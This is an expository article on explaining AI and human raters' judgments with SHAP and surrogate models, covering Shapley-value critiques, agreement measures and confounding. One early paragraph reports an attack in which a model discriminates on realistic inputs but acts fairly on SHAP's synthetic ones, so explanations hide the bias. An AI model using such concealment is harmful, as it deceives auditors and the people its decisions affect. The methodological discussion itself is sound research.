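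Published results often leave the choice unclear. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes TreeSHAP as interventional, but Kumar and colleagues also list a conditional version, which estimates the averages from the number of training items that reach each leaf. Two studies that used TreeSHAP may therefore have computed different quantities. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for this reason, and argue that a ranking should always come with the assumptions behind it.

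### Errors in the calculation

Some criticisms of SHAP are about errors in estimating Shapley values, which exact computation removes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values for 3,200 inputs from six small datasets. The software ranked all the features correctly for only 3.5% of the inputs. This is a strict test, because swapping two nearly equal features counts as a failure, but about 70% of the inputs had more than four pairs of features in the wrong order.

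Conditional SHAP can also introduce error because the analyst has to estimate how the other features are distributed for every combination of known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show that using only exact matches in the data can give every feature equal credit, including those the surrogate ignores. If no other essay has exactly 437 words, or exactly the same value on any other feature, the essay being explained matches only itself. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over all the orders gives each feature an equal share. Counting near matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

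Interventional SHAP is easier to compute, but it relies on predictions for items that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. The attacker builds a model that discriminates against a group on realistic inputs but behaves fairly on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanation makes the model look fair. An analyst's surrogate may also be inaccurate on impossible items, even though it is not designed to deceive anyone. Its fidelity has been measured only on real items, so even an R² of 0.95 does not rule this out.

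*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise in which each prediction is multiplied by the probability of its input, so that impossible items contribute almost nothing. The attributions then add up to a difference in that product, which is harder to interpret than a difference in ratings.

### Correct numbers that answer another question

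Other criticisms apply even when SHAP values are computed exactly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction for an item with $x=1$ is 2, so the feature's attribution is +2. Someone who wanted a higher score might conclude that $x$ should be larger, but raising it to 2 would lower the prediction to 1. An essay may likewise get a positive attribution for its length when it is already at the ideal length. The attribution correctly compares the essay with an average one, but it doesn't predict the effect of making the essay longer. Plotting the attribution against length for many essays would show the peak.

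Their criticism of models that multiply features is similar. If a surrogate multiplies length by citations, each measured from its average, and the two are independent, an answer with a length of 0.5 and a citation value of 4 gets a bonus of 2. SHAP gives each feature 1, and it would split the bonus equally for any other pair of values. This is a more extreme version of the equal split in the four-rating example. Finding out whether features work together requires looking at the predictions for combinations of them.

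Huang and Marques-Silva raise a stronger objection, that SHAP gives credit to features irrelevant to a prediction. By their definition, a set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

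One of their examples has three yes-or-no features and can be restated as a rule for rating answers. An answer that makes factual claims passes only if it has citations, and one without them passes only if it is friendly. A friendly answer that makes factual claims but has no citations would fail whatever its tone, so its tone is irrelevant. If all eight combinations of features are equally likely, the Shapley values for this answer are −1/4 for making factual claims, −3/8 for lacking citations and +1/8 for the friendly tone.

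Tone gets its credit from coalitions that don't include whether the answer makes factual claims. If only the tone is known, a friendly answer has a 75% chance of passing, compared with 50% for answers in general. Under the same rule, a relevant feature can also get no credit. A friendly answer with citations passes, and making factual claims belongs to a minimal sufficient set for that result. But the Shapley value of making factual claims is zero, because knowing this feature raises the chance of passing in one coalition and lowers it equally in another.

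The features in this example are independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP agree, and grouping features or refitting the model would not change the SHAP values. They are also calculated correctly. SHAP measures how knowing each feature changes the expected result, while Huang and Marques-Silva ask which features guarantee this particular result.

The critics do not accept this difference as a defense of SHAP. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) points out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a contribution of zero for any feature with "no influence" on the prediction. The objection to that promise is fair, because "no influence" is ambiguous. Changing the tone of this answer would not change its result, but tone does influence the results of other answers, and SHAP averages over those.

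Huang and Marques-Silva checked every possible rule with four yes-or-no features. For 99.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature received credit on at least one of the rule's 16 inputs, and for 62%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) report that an irrelevant feature had the largest Shapley value for 1.9% of the rules, which works out to only 0.16% of all the inputs. None of these percentages is an error rate for studies of raters, because surrogates fitted to real ratings are unlikely to resemble rules chosen at random.

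The critics later proposed a repair that keeps the Shapley value. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) trace the problem entirely to the choice of payoff. In the version used in *The Explanation Game* (2025), a coalition's payoff depends only on whether its features are sufficient for the prediction. If sufficient coalitions have a payoff of 1 and all others have 0, the factual claims and the missing citations each get 1/2 in the failing answer, and tone gets 0. Failed checks in the pass-or-fail checklists likewise got equal shares because any one of them was sufficient to fail the report.

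These new values add up to 1 instead of the rating, and they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the rating. They are also harder to apply to numerical ratings, because the analyst has to decide how close two ratings must be to count as the same. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a two-feature example, here with 3 points added to each prediction. The model predicts 4.0 whenever the first feature is present. Without the first feature, it predicts 4.5 if the second is present and 2.5 if not.

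For an item with both features, ordinary SHAP gives the first feature a value of 0 and the second 0.25, although the first alone guarantees the prediction of 4.0. If only an exact 4.0 counts as the same rating, the repaired method gives the first feature all the credit. But if the analyst allows a difference of half a point, the second feature alone is also sufficient, and each feature gets half the credit.

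## Comparing attributions across humans, models and model families

Two raters' attributions may differ because the raters respond to different things or because the analyst treated their ratings differently. In the example with two measures of length, changing the surrogate moved word count from first place to last, even though the ratings stayed the same. A fair comparison therefore varies only the rater.

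### What to hold fixed

The raters should all rate the same items under the same instructions, because features correlate differently in different datasets. In one dataset that Cao and colleagues examined, the more verbose response was preferred 79% of the time, and in another only 27% of the time. If one rater rated the first dataset and another rated the second, a difference between the datasets would look like a difference between the raters.

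Every rater's surrogate should use the same features and one shared set of feature scores. If each model scores clarity separately, a difference in the importance of clarity may only mean that the models disagree about which answers are clear. The type of surrogate, the form of SHAP and the background sample should also be the same. Each surrogate's fidelity should be checked, since one that reproduces little of its rater's variation will give every feature a small attribution.

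Raters also use scales differently. If one spreads its ratings from 1 to 10 and another stays between 6 and 8, every feature will seem less important to the second rater. Dividing each rater's ratings by their standard deviation removes this difference, but the analyst should still report the difference in spread, because it matters if a rater barely separates good answers from bad ones.

Comparing classes of raters requires several members of each class. Averaging ten people's ratings cancels much of their individual variation, so the average will look steadier than any single model. If two models from one company differ as much as models from different companies do, the results are weak evidence about model families.

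### Measuring agreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposed six measures of agreement after asking practitioners what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. The study compared explanation methods, but the measures work equally well for raters. Suppose that two raters have these importances, with a sign added to show whether more of the feature raises or lowers the rating:

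| Feature | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| Citations | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Friendly tone | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Spelling errors | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that appear on both raters' lists. Here the raters' top two features have only length in common, so the overlap is 50%. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives formulas for these versions.

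The overlap between two lists of top features should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of k features out of d share k²/d features on average. If each list contains two of four features, they share one on average, so an overlap of 50% is no better than chance. The essay models for Expression and Conventions shared 15 to 18 of their top 20 features out of 61, compared with about 6.6 expected by chance.

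Rank correlation uses the whole list. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of features that both raters put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Our raters order only citations and tone differently, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. They agree on the sign of 75% of the features, because citations raise one rater's ratings and lower the other's. A good report gives more than one of these measures, since raters can match on one and differ on another.

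Comparing two raters' feature importances doesn't show how much of their disagreement is noise. To estimate that, the analyst can split one rater's items at random into two halves, fit a surrogate to each half, and compare the two sets of importances. If the two halves share only seven of their top ten features, two raters that share seven may not differ at all. As with the split for testing fidelity, related items should stay in the same half.

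Each half has only half the data, so its importances are noisier than those from the full set. If the halves correlate at $r_h$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full set as $2r_h/(1+r_h)$. The correlation that two raters would have without this noise is then

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}},$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the observed correlation between raters A and B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their reliabilities.

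### The lens model and policy capturing

Psychologists were estimating how people weigh evidence long before language models existed. In the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, a person can't observe a quality such as honesty directly and has to infer it from visible cues. In policy capturing, a method that grew out of this idea, a person judges many cases and the researcher fits a regression that predicts the judgments from the cues. The fitted weights describe the person's "policy". A surrogate for a language model similarly predicts the model's ratings from features.

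*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises this research as finding that linear models usually fit human judgments well, although people apply their weights inconsistently. Even people with considerable experience of a task weigh the cues differently from one another.

The lens model comes with an equation for how closely judgments match the truth. In the notation of *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies it to language models, the correlation between judgments and truth is

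$$r_a=R_e R_s\,G+\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}\;C.$$

$R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and $R_s$ measures how well they predict the judgments, so $R_s^2$ is the R² of a linear surrogate on the items used to fit it. $G$ is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between their residuals.

The equation also works for two raters if the second rater's ratings replace the truth. Suppose linear surrogates reproduce 64% of the variation in each rater's ratings, so both values of $R$ are 0.8. If the raters use identical weights, $G$ is 1, but their ratings correlate at only 0.64 when $C$ is 0. Low agreement between ratings is therefore weak evidence that the raters use different weights.

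*Represented but misread* tested language models on deceptive reviews and found that post-trained models (post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). The models ignored the most useful single cue, first-person pronouns, which had a correlation of −0.33.

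### Comparing models with a court and a bank

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) used policy capturing to compare language models with organisations. It fitted the same kind of logistic regression to an organisation's past decisions and to each model's decisions on the same cases. It then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 if the weights are proportional, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite.

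One organisation was the European Court of Human Rights, with 1,000 decisions about the right to a fair trial and 45 yes-or-no cues. Similarities for the ten models ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to +0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini, so both extremes came from the same family. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cues, but that probably explains little of its result, since Grok 4.1 Fast reached 0.842.

Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.906 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.682. The weights measured here therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

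The other organisation was a German bank whose records class 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. On a balanced set of 600, five models' similarities to the bank ranged from −0.25 to +0.06. The cues predicted the models' decisions with scores of 0.91 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing, so a poor fit to the models can't explain the low similarities. The score for the bank's classifications was lower, at 0.776. Noise in the bank's weights may have pulled the similarities towards zero, but it wouldn't make them consistently negative.

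Telling the models the bank's weights changed only some of their own weights. The share of weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, while the share on being a foreign worker fell for four of the five models and rose for none.

Weller and Barkett also compared the fitted weights with the importance the models themselves assigned to each cue. Claude rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, which they treat as contradicting its fitted weights. The contradiction is clear after Claude was given the bank's weights, when the cue's fitted share was 0.03. It is less clear before that, when the share was 0.15, slightly more than the bank's 0.13.

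### JudgeProfile: similar perceptions, different weights

Two raters can disagree because they see different qualities in an answer or because they give the same qualities different weights. JudgeProfile (Cao et al., September 2026) tries to separate these explanations. Twenty-one language models chose the better response in 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In separate calls, each model also compared the responses in every pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. The models made each attribute comparison twice, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million calls.

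When two models chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. For example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which of two responses gave better advice about home workouts. But all 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found response A more insightful.

Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus", but the 85.9% depends on a strict filter. The filter excludes the two smallest models, which tended to pick whichever response came second. Including them lowers the figure to 83.6%. More importantly, the filter counts a comparison only if both models gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order changed. Among pairs with different winners, 22% of the comparisons met this condition, presumably those where the difference was easiest to see.

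With a single reading of each attribute, the figure falls to 69.5%. On matched items, agreement with single readings was 76.5% about attributes and 76.7% about winners, so the models did not agree more about attributes than about winners. They agreed about clear differences, but less about some of the attributes that mattered most to their choices. When winners differed, agreement was 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy, but 91.5% for harmfulness.

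In a small study with a similar result, seven people agreed on 57.6% of winners and 92.8% of attributes in 21 response pairs. The researchers chose both the pairs and the two or three attributes to ask about, so these figures don't show how common the pattern is.

To estimate the weights, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each model's choices from its own attribute comparisons. The weights were highly reproducible, with split-half reliabilities from 0.911 to 0.986 for the 19 main models. Between models, the average correlation was only 0.609. Even if every model were as unreliable as the worst one, correcting for noise would raise this to no more than about

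$$\frac{0.609}{\sqrt{0.911\times0.911}}\approx0.67.$$

The researchers reached a similar answer by simulation. They gave all 19 models the same true weights, generated new choices and refitted the regressions. The fitted weights correlated at 0.944. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.609 by 0.944 gives 0.645, so noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between models.

The differences also don't come only from how each model judged the attributes. When every regression used the majority's attribute comparisons, the average correlation between weights was 0.575. Even two generations of one family can apparently have quite different weights. With these shared comparisons, following instructions had more weight than correctness for Gemma 4 31B, while empathy had more weight than correctness for Gemma 3 27B.

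But different weights don't always lead to different choices. Replacing a model's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B reduced the accuracy of the regressions only from 0.822 to 0.799, while replacing its attribute comparisons reduced it to 0.739. Cao and colleagues warn that the two replacements are not equally large, but one would expect changing the weights to have a small effect when many of the 87 attributes are correlated.

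These are logistic weights, which can rank attributes differently from SHAP values. In a linear surrogate, a feature's global SHAP importance is the size of its weight times the feature's average distance from its mean. The models found a difference in verbosity in about 70% of comparisons and in harmfulness in about 13%. With equal weights, verbosity would have about five times the global importance of harmfulness. We therefore can't infer from the correlation of 0.609 between weights how closely the models' SHAP rankings would agree.

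### Two loan studies that seem to disagree

In late 2025, two studies by overlapping teams used SHAP to compare language models with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on the same LendingClub loan records. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong overlap in the leading features. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SHAP values were weakly correlated and agreed in direction little more often than chance.

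LightGBM was not a surrogate in these studies. It learned from the loans' actual outcomes, while the language models estimated each borrower's chance of repaying without any training examples. The researchers ran SHAP directly on the language models, using 250 loans and about 440 calls per loan. These are some of the global importances from AlMarri, Marti and colleagues:

| Model | Sub-grade | Grade | Annual income | Interest rate | Term of the loan |
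|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.046 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Income and some measure of credit grade matter to every model, which supports the claim of overlap, but the language models rank the features very differently from LightGBM. The study's full table has ten features. Leaving ties aside, LightGBM and Gemma put 21 pairs of features in the same order and 20 in opposite orders. The counts are 22 and 20 for Llama, and 19 and 21 for Qwen, so Kendall's τ with LightGBM is close to zero for all three language models.

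Much of the difference in how the models rank features comes from redundant features. A sub-grade such as B3 already contains the grade B, so LightGBM can rely almost entirely on the sub-grade. In the language models, the grade had a larger share of the attribution. If the analyst grouped the two as one feature, the models' attributions would look more alike.

The table also shows why raw importances can mislead. Income accounts for a larger share of the ten features' total importance in Qwen (21%) than in Gemma (12%). Its raw importance is nevertheless lower in Qwen (0.014, compared with 0.031 in Gemma) because Qwen's estimates moved less in response to everything.

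AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues compared the order of all the features, not just the leading ones. Across four language models, the average τ with LightGBM was 0.148, so about 57% of feature pairs were in the same order. Many loan features have importances near zero, and with only four random feature orders per loan, their ranks must be mostly noise. The study also replaced the Llama model with a smaller one and added Mistral 7B, so part of the difference may come from the models.

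The paper says it used only the numeric features, which are 12 of the 21. The figures for direction do cover 12 features, but the rank correlations appear to cover all 21. For example, Qwen's τ of 0.190 equals 40/210, and 21 features form 210 pairs. No whole number divided by 66, the number of pairs from 12 features, rounds to 0.190.

The directions agreed for 60.4% of the numeric features, or about 7 out of 12, compared with 6 expected by chance. This comparison leaves out sub-grade, for which AlMarri, Marti and colleagues found that LightGBM and the language models agreed in direction. So the two studies are compatible. A few features are important in both LightGBM and the language models, but the models distribute importance differently across features, and the direction of the other features' effects often differs.

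Some disagreements in direction may also come from correlated features. A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. The language models' direction is intuitive, since riskier borrowers pay higher rates. But LightGBM can already get the risk from the sub-grade, in which case the interest rate shows only how a loan differs from others in its sub-grade. The positive direction therefore doesn't mean that LightGBM predicts high-interest loans to be safe.

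Both studies also asked the language models whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect. In AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, the answers matched the direction of the model's own SHAP values for 25% to 50% of features, averaged over loans and two other financial tasks. Guessing would give 33%. Asking for a reason as well raised the range to 29% to 57%. On loans, Gemma's answers matched for 8 out of 12 features with either prompt.

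The prompt's wording may have lowered these scores. The question was what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", and a model could reasonably answer "positive" about any feature that helps with the task. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues asked about the effect on the loan application. All three models answered that a high debt-to-income ratio hurts an applicant. The SHAP values matched this answer for two of them, but for Gemma, very high ratios had positive SHAP values.

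### People and models rating the same texts

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language models with 216 people. The raters read short explanations of why a streaming service had recommended a film and scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as how satisfying or convincing they were.

People and models both gave higher ratings to longer explanations. The rank correlation between word count and rating was 0.458 for people and 0.506 for the models. Both also gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read. The correlation between rating and a standard reading-ease score was −0.307 for people and −0.533 for the models, so the two groups differ more on readability than on length. The length correlations don't control for readability, or vice versa.

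The models agreed much more on how they ranked explanations than on the scores they gave. Their average τ with one another was 0.662, but their agreement on the actual scores never rose above 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some models gave higher scores overall, so comparing raw ratings would exaggerate the differences between them.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* offers a way to test the gap between people and a model directly, instead of comparing two noisy lists of importances. It assumes that people's ratings of an answer depend on a hidden score $Z^h$, and a language model's ratings on another hidden score,

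$$Z^l=\beta Z^h+\gamma^{\top}X,$$

where $X$ contains measured features such as length. The constant $\beta$ shows how strongly the model's score follows people's. Each entry of $\gamma$ shows how far a feature shifts the model's score when people's hidden score stays the same.

People and the language model have separate cut-offs for turning hidden scores into ratings, so a language model that gives higher ratings overall isn't mistaken for one that responds to different features. To fit the statistical model, the analyst first estimates the probability that the language model gives each possible rating, asking it many times if necessary. These probabilities determine $Z^l$. The analyst then uses ordered logistic regression to predict the human ratings from $Z^l$ and $X$, and a standard test to check whether an entry of $\gamma$ differs from zero.

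The test covers only the features in $X$, and any unmeasured cause of the gap can distort their coefficients.

### False stability

Raters can look alike because the features capture few of the differences between them. If length is the surrogates' only feature, the predictions for any two raters will have a correlation of 1 or −1, whatever else the raters respond to.

A long list doesn't solve the problem if its features are correlated. Suppose that ten standardised features all correlate with each other at 0.5. One rater gives equal weight to the first five and ignores the rest, while another does the reverse. For two such groups of $m$ features with correlation $\rho$, the raters' ratings correlate at

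$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

which is 0.83 here, although the raters have no feature in common. The cosine similarity of their weights is 0. The analyst should therefore compare weights or attributions as well as predictions, and include items on which the features come apart, such as short answers with good evidence.

People's and models' ratings of the film explanations may correlate with length for different reasons. One of the five types that people rated was much shorter than the others, averaging about 28 words across the full collection, and it had the lowest average rating from both people and models. Those explanations also contained less information. If people rated them low for lacking information and models rated them low for being short, both groups' ratings would still correlate positively with length.

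### False instability

Raters can also look different because their weights are poorly estimated. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed how 1,396 people rated 29,347 chatbot responses. People differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17, so if the weights follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people would have a weight between 0.06 and 0.40.

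The median participant had only six conversations. Weights estimated separately from two halves of each person's conversations had a correlation of just 0.021, averaged over 12 features. The correlation can be this low even if people have stable preferences. In simulated data with stable differences of the estimated size, it was still only 0.044 for length. Dividing by a reliability that low would give a meaningless correction, so the only remedy is to collect more ratings from each person.

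Ratings from language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studied how twelve models judged general statements, such as "ducks lay eggs". Smaller models seemed to lack a pattern found in people's judgments, but the pattern appeared in all twelve when the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of models.

Within single datasets, the JudgeProfile weights correlated between models at 0.107 to 0.409, far below the 0.609 for all the data. The lowest correlation came from a dataset with 617 pairs, where even the weights from two halves of the same model's data correlated at only 0.225. On MT-Bench, the correlation between models was also low, at 0.175, but the split-half correlation was 0.780, which suggests that the models really differ. However, MT-Bench has only 80 questions for its 4,000 pairs, so random halves contain the same questions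 and probably make the weights look more reliable than they are.

A narrow range of ratings has the same effect as too few items. When Weller and Barkett told Grok that it was approving too few loans, it approved 99.5% of the 600 applicants. That left three rejections from which to estimate the weights of 20 cues, so the researchers excluded the result. A rater that gives nearly every essay a 7 or an 8 has a milder form of the same problem, and comparing it with other raters requires more essays that it would rate higher or lower.

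## Why an important feature may not be the rater's criterion

When length ranks first in a SHAP chart, the surrogate's predictions depend more on length than on any other listed feature. This does not establish that the rater rewards length or that a longer answer would have scored higher. Length is a criterion only if changing it, and nothing else, changes the rater's rating.

Some raters do favour length itself. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) padded answers to almost three times their length. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards the padded versions, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. All four usually preferred a longer answer when it was more complete, so length could predict the ratings of all four models, even though only two leaned towards padding.

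### A criterion that nobody measured

Suppose accuracy, length and the rating all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rater responds only to accuracy, so the rating equals accuracy. Length correlates with accuracy at 0.6, perhaps because people who know more also write more.

If the analyst measures length but not accuracy, the best linear surrogate predicts a rating of 0.6 times the length. Its R² is 0.6², or 0.36, and length gets all the importance. An answer one standard deviation longer than average has an attribution of +0.6 for length, although adding words to it would not change its rating.

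Leaving out a criterion can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using simulated customers who may renew a subscription. The article, which Lundberg co-wrote, is part of the SHAP documentation. In the simulation, customers who need the product are more likely to renew and to report bugs, but the model has no feature for need. Its SHAP values show that reporting more bugs raises the predicted chance of renewal. In fact, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes it less likely.

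Discounts help a little, but they seem to put customers off because the sales team offers them to people who need the product least. Similarly, if weak writers use more quotations, a surrogate might give quotations a negative effect even though the rater rewards them.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, looked for a criterion that might explain why raters favor longer answers. Their raters compared two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 59.0 percentage points more often when people had preferred the more informative answer (the one with more explanation, facts or context). After the researchers made the answers equally long, the gap was still 44.6 points. Telling such a rater to ignore length would probably leave most of the gap.

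Zou and colleagues call informativeness the root cause of length bias, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Equalising the lengths shrank the gap by about a quarter, so length may have its own effect, unless equalising them also removed information. GPT-4o also judged which answers were more informative, so the measure was not independent of GPT-4o's preferences as a rater.

### A criterion measured badly

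Measuring accuracy helps, but the measure may be noisy. Suppose that the analyst's accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of their variance comes from true accuracy and the rest is random error. After standardising, the scores correlate with the rating at $\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.84, and with length at 0.6 × 0.84, or about 0.50. The regression weights are

$$w_{\text{accuracy}}=\frac{0.84-0.50\times0.60}{1-0.50^2}\approx0.72,\qquad w_{\text{length}}=\frac{0.60-0.50\times0.84}{1-0.50^2}\approx0.24.$$

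Length gets a weight because it helps predict the part of accuracy that the noisy scores miss. If the two features have similarly shaped distributions, length receives about a quarter of the total importance, even though the rater ignores it. R² is now about 0.74, so this error can occur even when fidelity is good.

More generally, if accuracy and length correlate at $c$ and the accuracy scores have reliability $\alpha$, the weights are

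$$w_{\text{accuracy}}=\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\,(1-c^2)}{1-\alpha c^2},\qquad w_{\text{length}}=\frac{c\,(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha c^2}.$$

With $c$ at 0.6, they change as follows:

| Reliability of the accuracy scores | Weight of accuracy | Weight of length | Length's share of importance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 25% | 0.74 |
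| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 47% | 0.55 |
| Accuracy not measured | – | 0.60 | 100% | 0.36 |

Length ranks first when the reliability is below $c^2$, which is 0.36 here. Some scores from language models have about that reliability, such as those for understandability in the earlier study of conversations.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, a false link between ice cream and deaths remained in 92% of the runs.

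Collecting more data makes this worse, because it narrows the interval around a wrong estimate. In the example with a reliability of 0.7, the true effect of length is zero, but 500 answers would give a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.29 for its weight, and 5,000 answers would give 0.22 to 0.26. Refitting the surrogate on resampled data would also produce a narrow range around the wrong value.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which take measurement error into account. Here, the analyst can correct for the error by dividing the accuracy scores' two correlations by $\sqrt{0.7}$, which restores their true values of 1 and 0.6 and reduces the weight of length to zero. But the analyst has to know that the reliability is 0.7. If the analyst thinks it is 0.8, length keeps a weight of about 0.11.

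Dillon and colleagues suggest double machine learning, which predicts both the feature of interest and the outcome from the other features, then checks whether the prediction errors are related. In their simulation, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals, though SHAP had ranked advertising among the top three features. However, they had measured the causes of advertising spending exactly, while the accuracy scores here are noisy. With these scores and linear models, double machine learning would give length a weight of 0.24, the same as the ordinary regression.

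These corrections deal only with random error. Suppose whoever scores accuracy favors long answers, so that every score equals the true accuracy plus 0.3 times the length. Scoring the answers again would give identical results, so the reliability would be 1. The surrogate could reproduce the ratings perfectly by subtracting 0.3 times the length from the accuracy scores. SHAP would then show length lowering the ratings of long answers, as though the rater disliked them.

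### Names that promise more than their formulas

A feature can also look like a criterion because of its name. Many readers would take "analytical sophistication" to describe the quality of a student's analysis. In Hemenway and Wolfe's list, it combines dense syntax, academic words and "sophisticated" words. A word counts as "sophisticated" if it is on a fixed list or has more than eight characters. "Evidence strength" includes response completeness, so it depends partly on the number of sentences.

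A high ranking for "analytical sophistication" would support a claim about vocabulary and syntax. To support a claim about analysis, the analyst would have to show that the feature tracks how people assess analysis. Hemenway and Wolfe warn that the importance of a composite feature like this does not imply that DeBERTa represents the quality it is named after.

### When low importance is misleading

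Conversely, a feature with little importance may still matter to the rater. Hemenway and Wolfe make this point about their own results, partly because their grammar features were crude. Poor measurement can greatly reduce a feature's apparent importance. In the table above, the rater responds only to accuracy, yet accuracy's weight falls from 1.00 to 0.47 at a reliability of 0.4.

A feature that rarely varies will also have low importance. Suppose that dangerous advice lowers an answer's rating by 3 points, but only one answer in 1,000 contains any. With a linear surrogate, the global importance of dangerous advice would be about 0.006 points. If the importance of length is 0.3 points, length looks 50 times as important.

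Opposite effects can also cancel out. A friendly tone might raise the rating of personal advice by half a point and lower the rating of legal advice by the same amount. If the two kinds of advice are equally common and no feature records the topic, the surrogate may find no relationship between tone and rating. Global importance ignores the signs of the attributions, but it can't recover these effects because they already cancelled out when the analyst fitted the surrogate.

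### Paramorphic models

Even perfectly predicting a rater's ratings doesn't show how the rater arrives at them. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, made this point about psychologists who assess patients. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to describe mathematical models that reproduce a person's judgments without revealing how the person made them. The chemical formula calcium carbonate similarly explains some properties of calcite and aragonite without revealing their crystal structures, which differ.

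In one of Hoffman's examples, two formulas, $X+Y$ and $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$, give the same result whenever $X+Y$ is not negative, so one cannot tell from a person's judgments which formula they used. Hoffman did not regard this as a defect, since a model can be scientifically useful without resembling the process behind the judgments.

Hoffman also discusses a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and described elaborate rules in which some scores mattered only in pairs and extreme scores counted for more. A model based on these rules correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, while a simple weighted sum of the scores correlated at 0.91. Hoffman suggests that people may like to think they are more complex than they are. But by Hoffman's own argument, the result doesn't show that the psychologist was adding up scores, because a weighted sum can closely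 approximate a more complicated rule.

These psychologists saw only the scores used in the model, so no other information about the person could affect their ratings. A language model rating an essay reads the whole text, most of which is not in the feature list.

Even in Hoffman's controlled setting, a feature can get a large weight without affecting the judgments. In another example, one feature correlates with the judgments at 0.40 and a second at zero, while the two features correlate with each other at 0.707. Their regression weights are 0.80 and −0.57. The second feature improves the prediction because subtracting it removes the part of the first that is unrelated to the judgments. Hoffman points out that it would get this weight even if the person judging had never seen it. Interventional SHAP would give it about 41% of the total importance.

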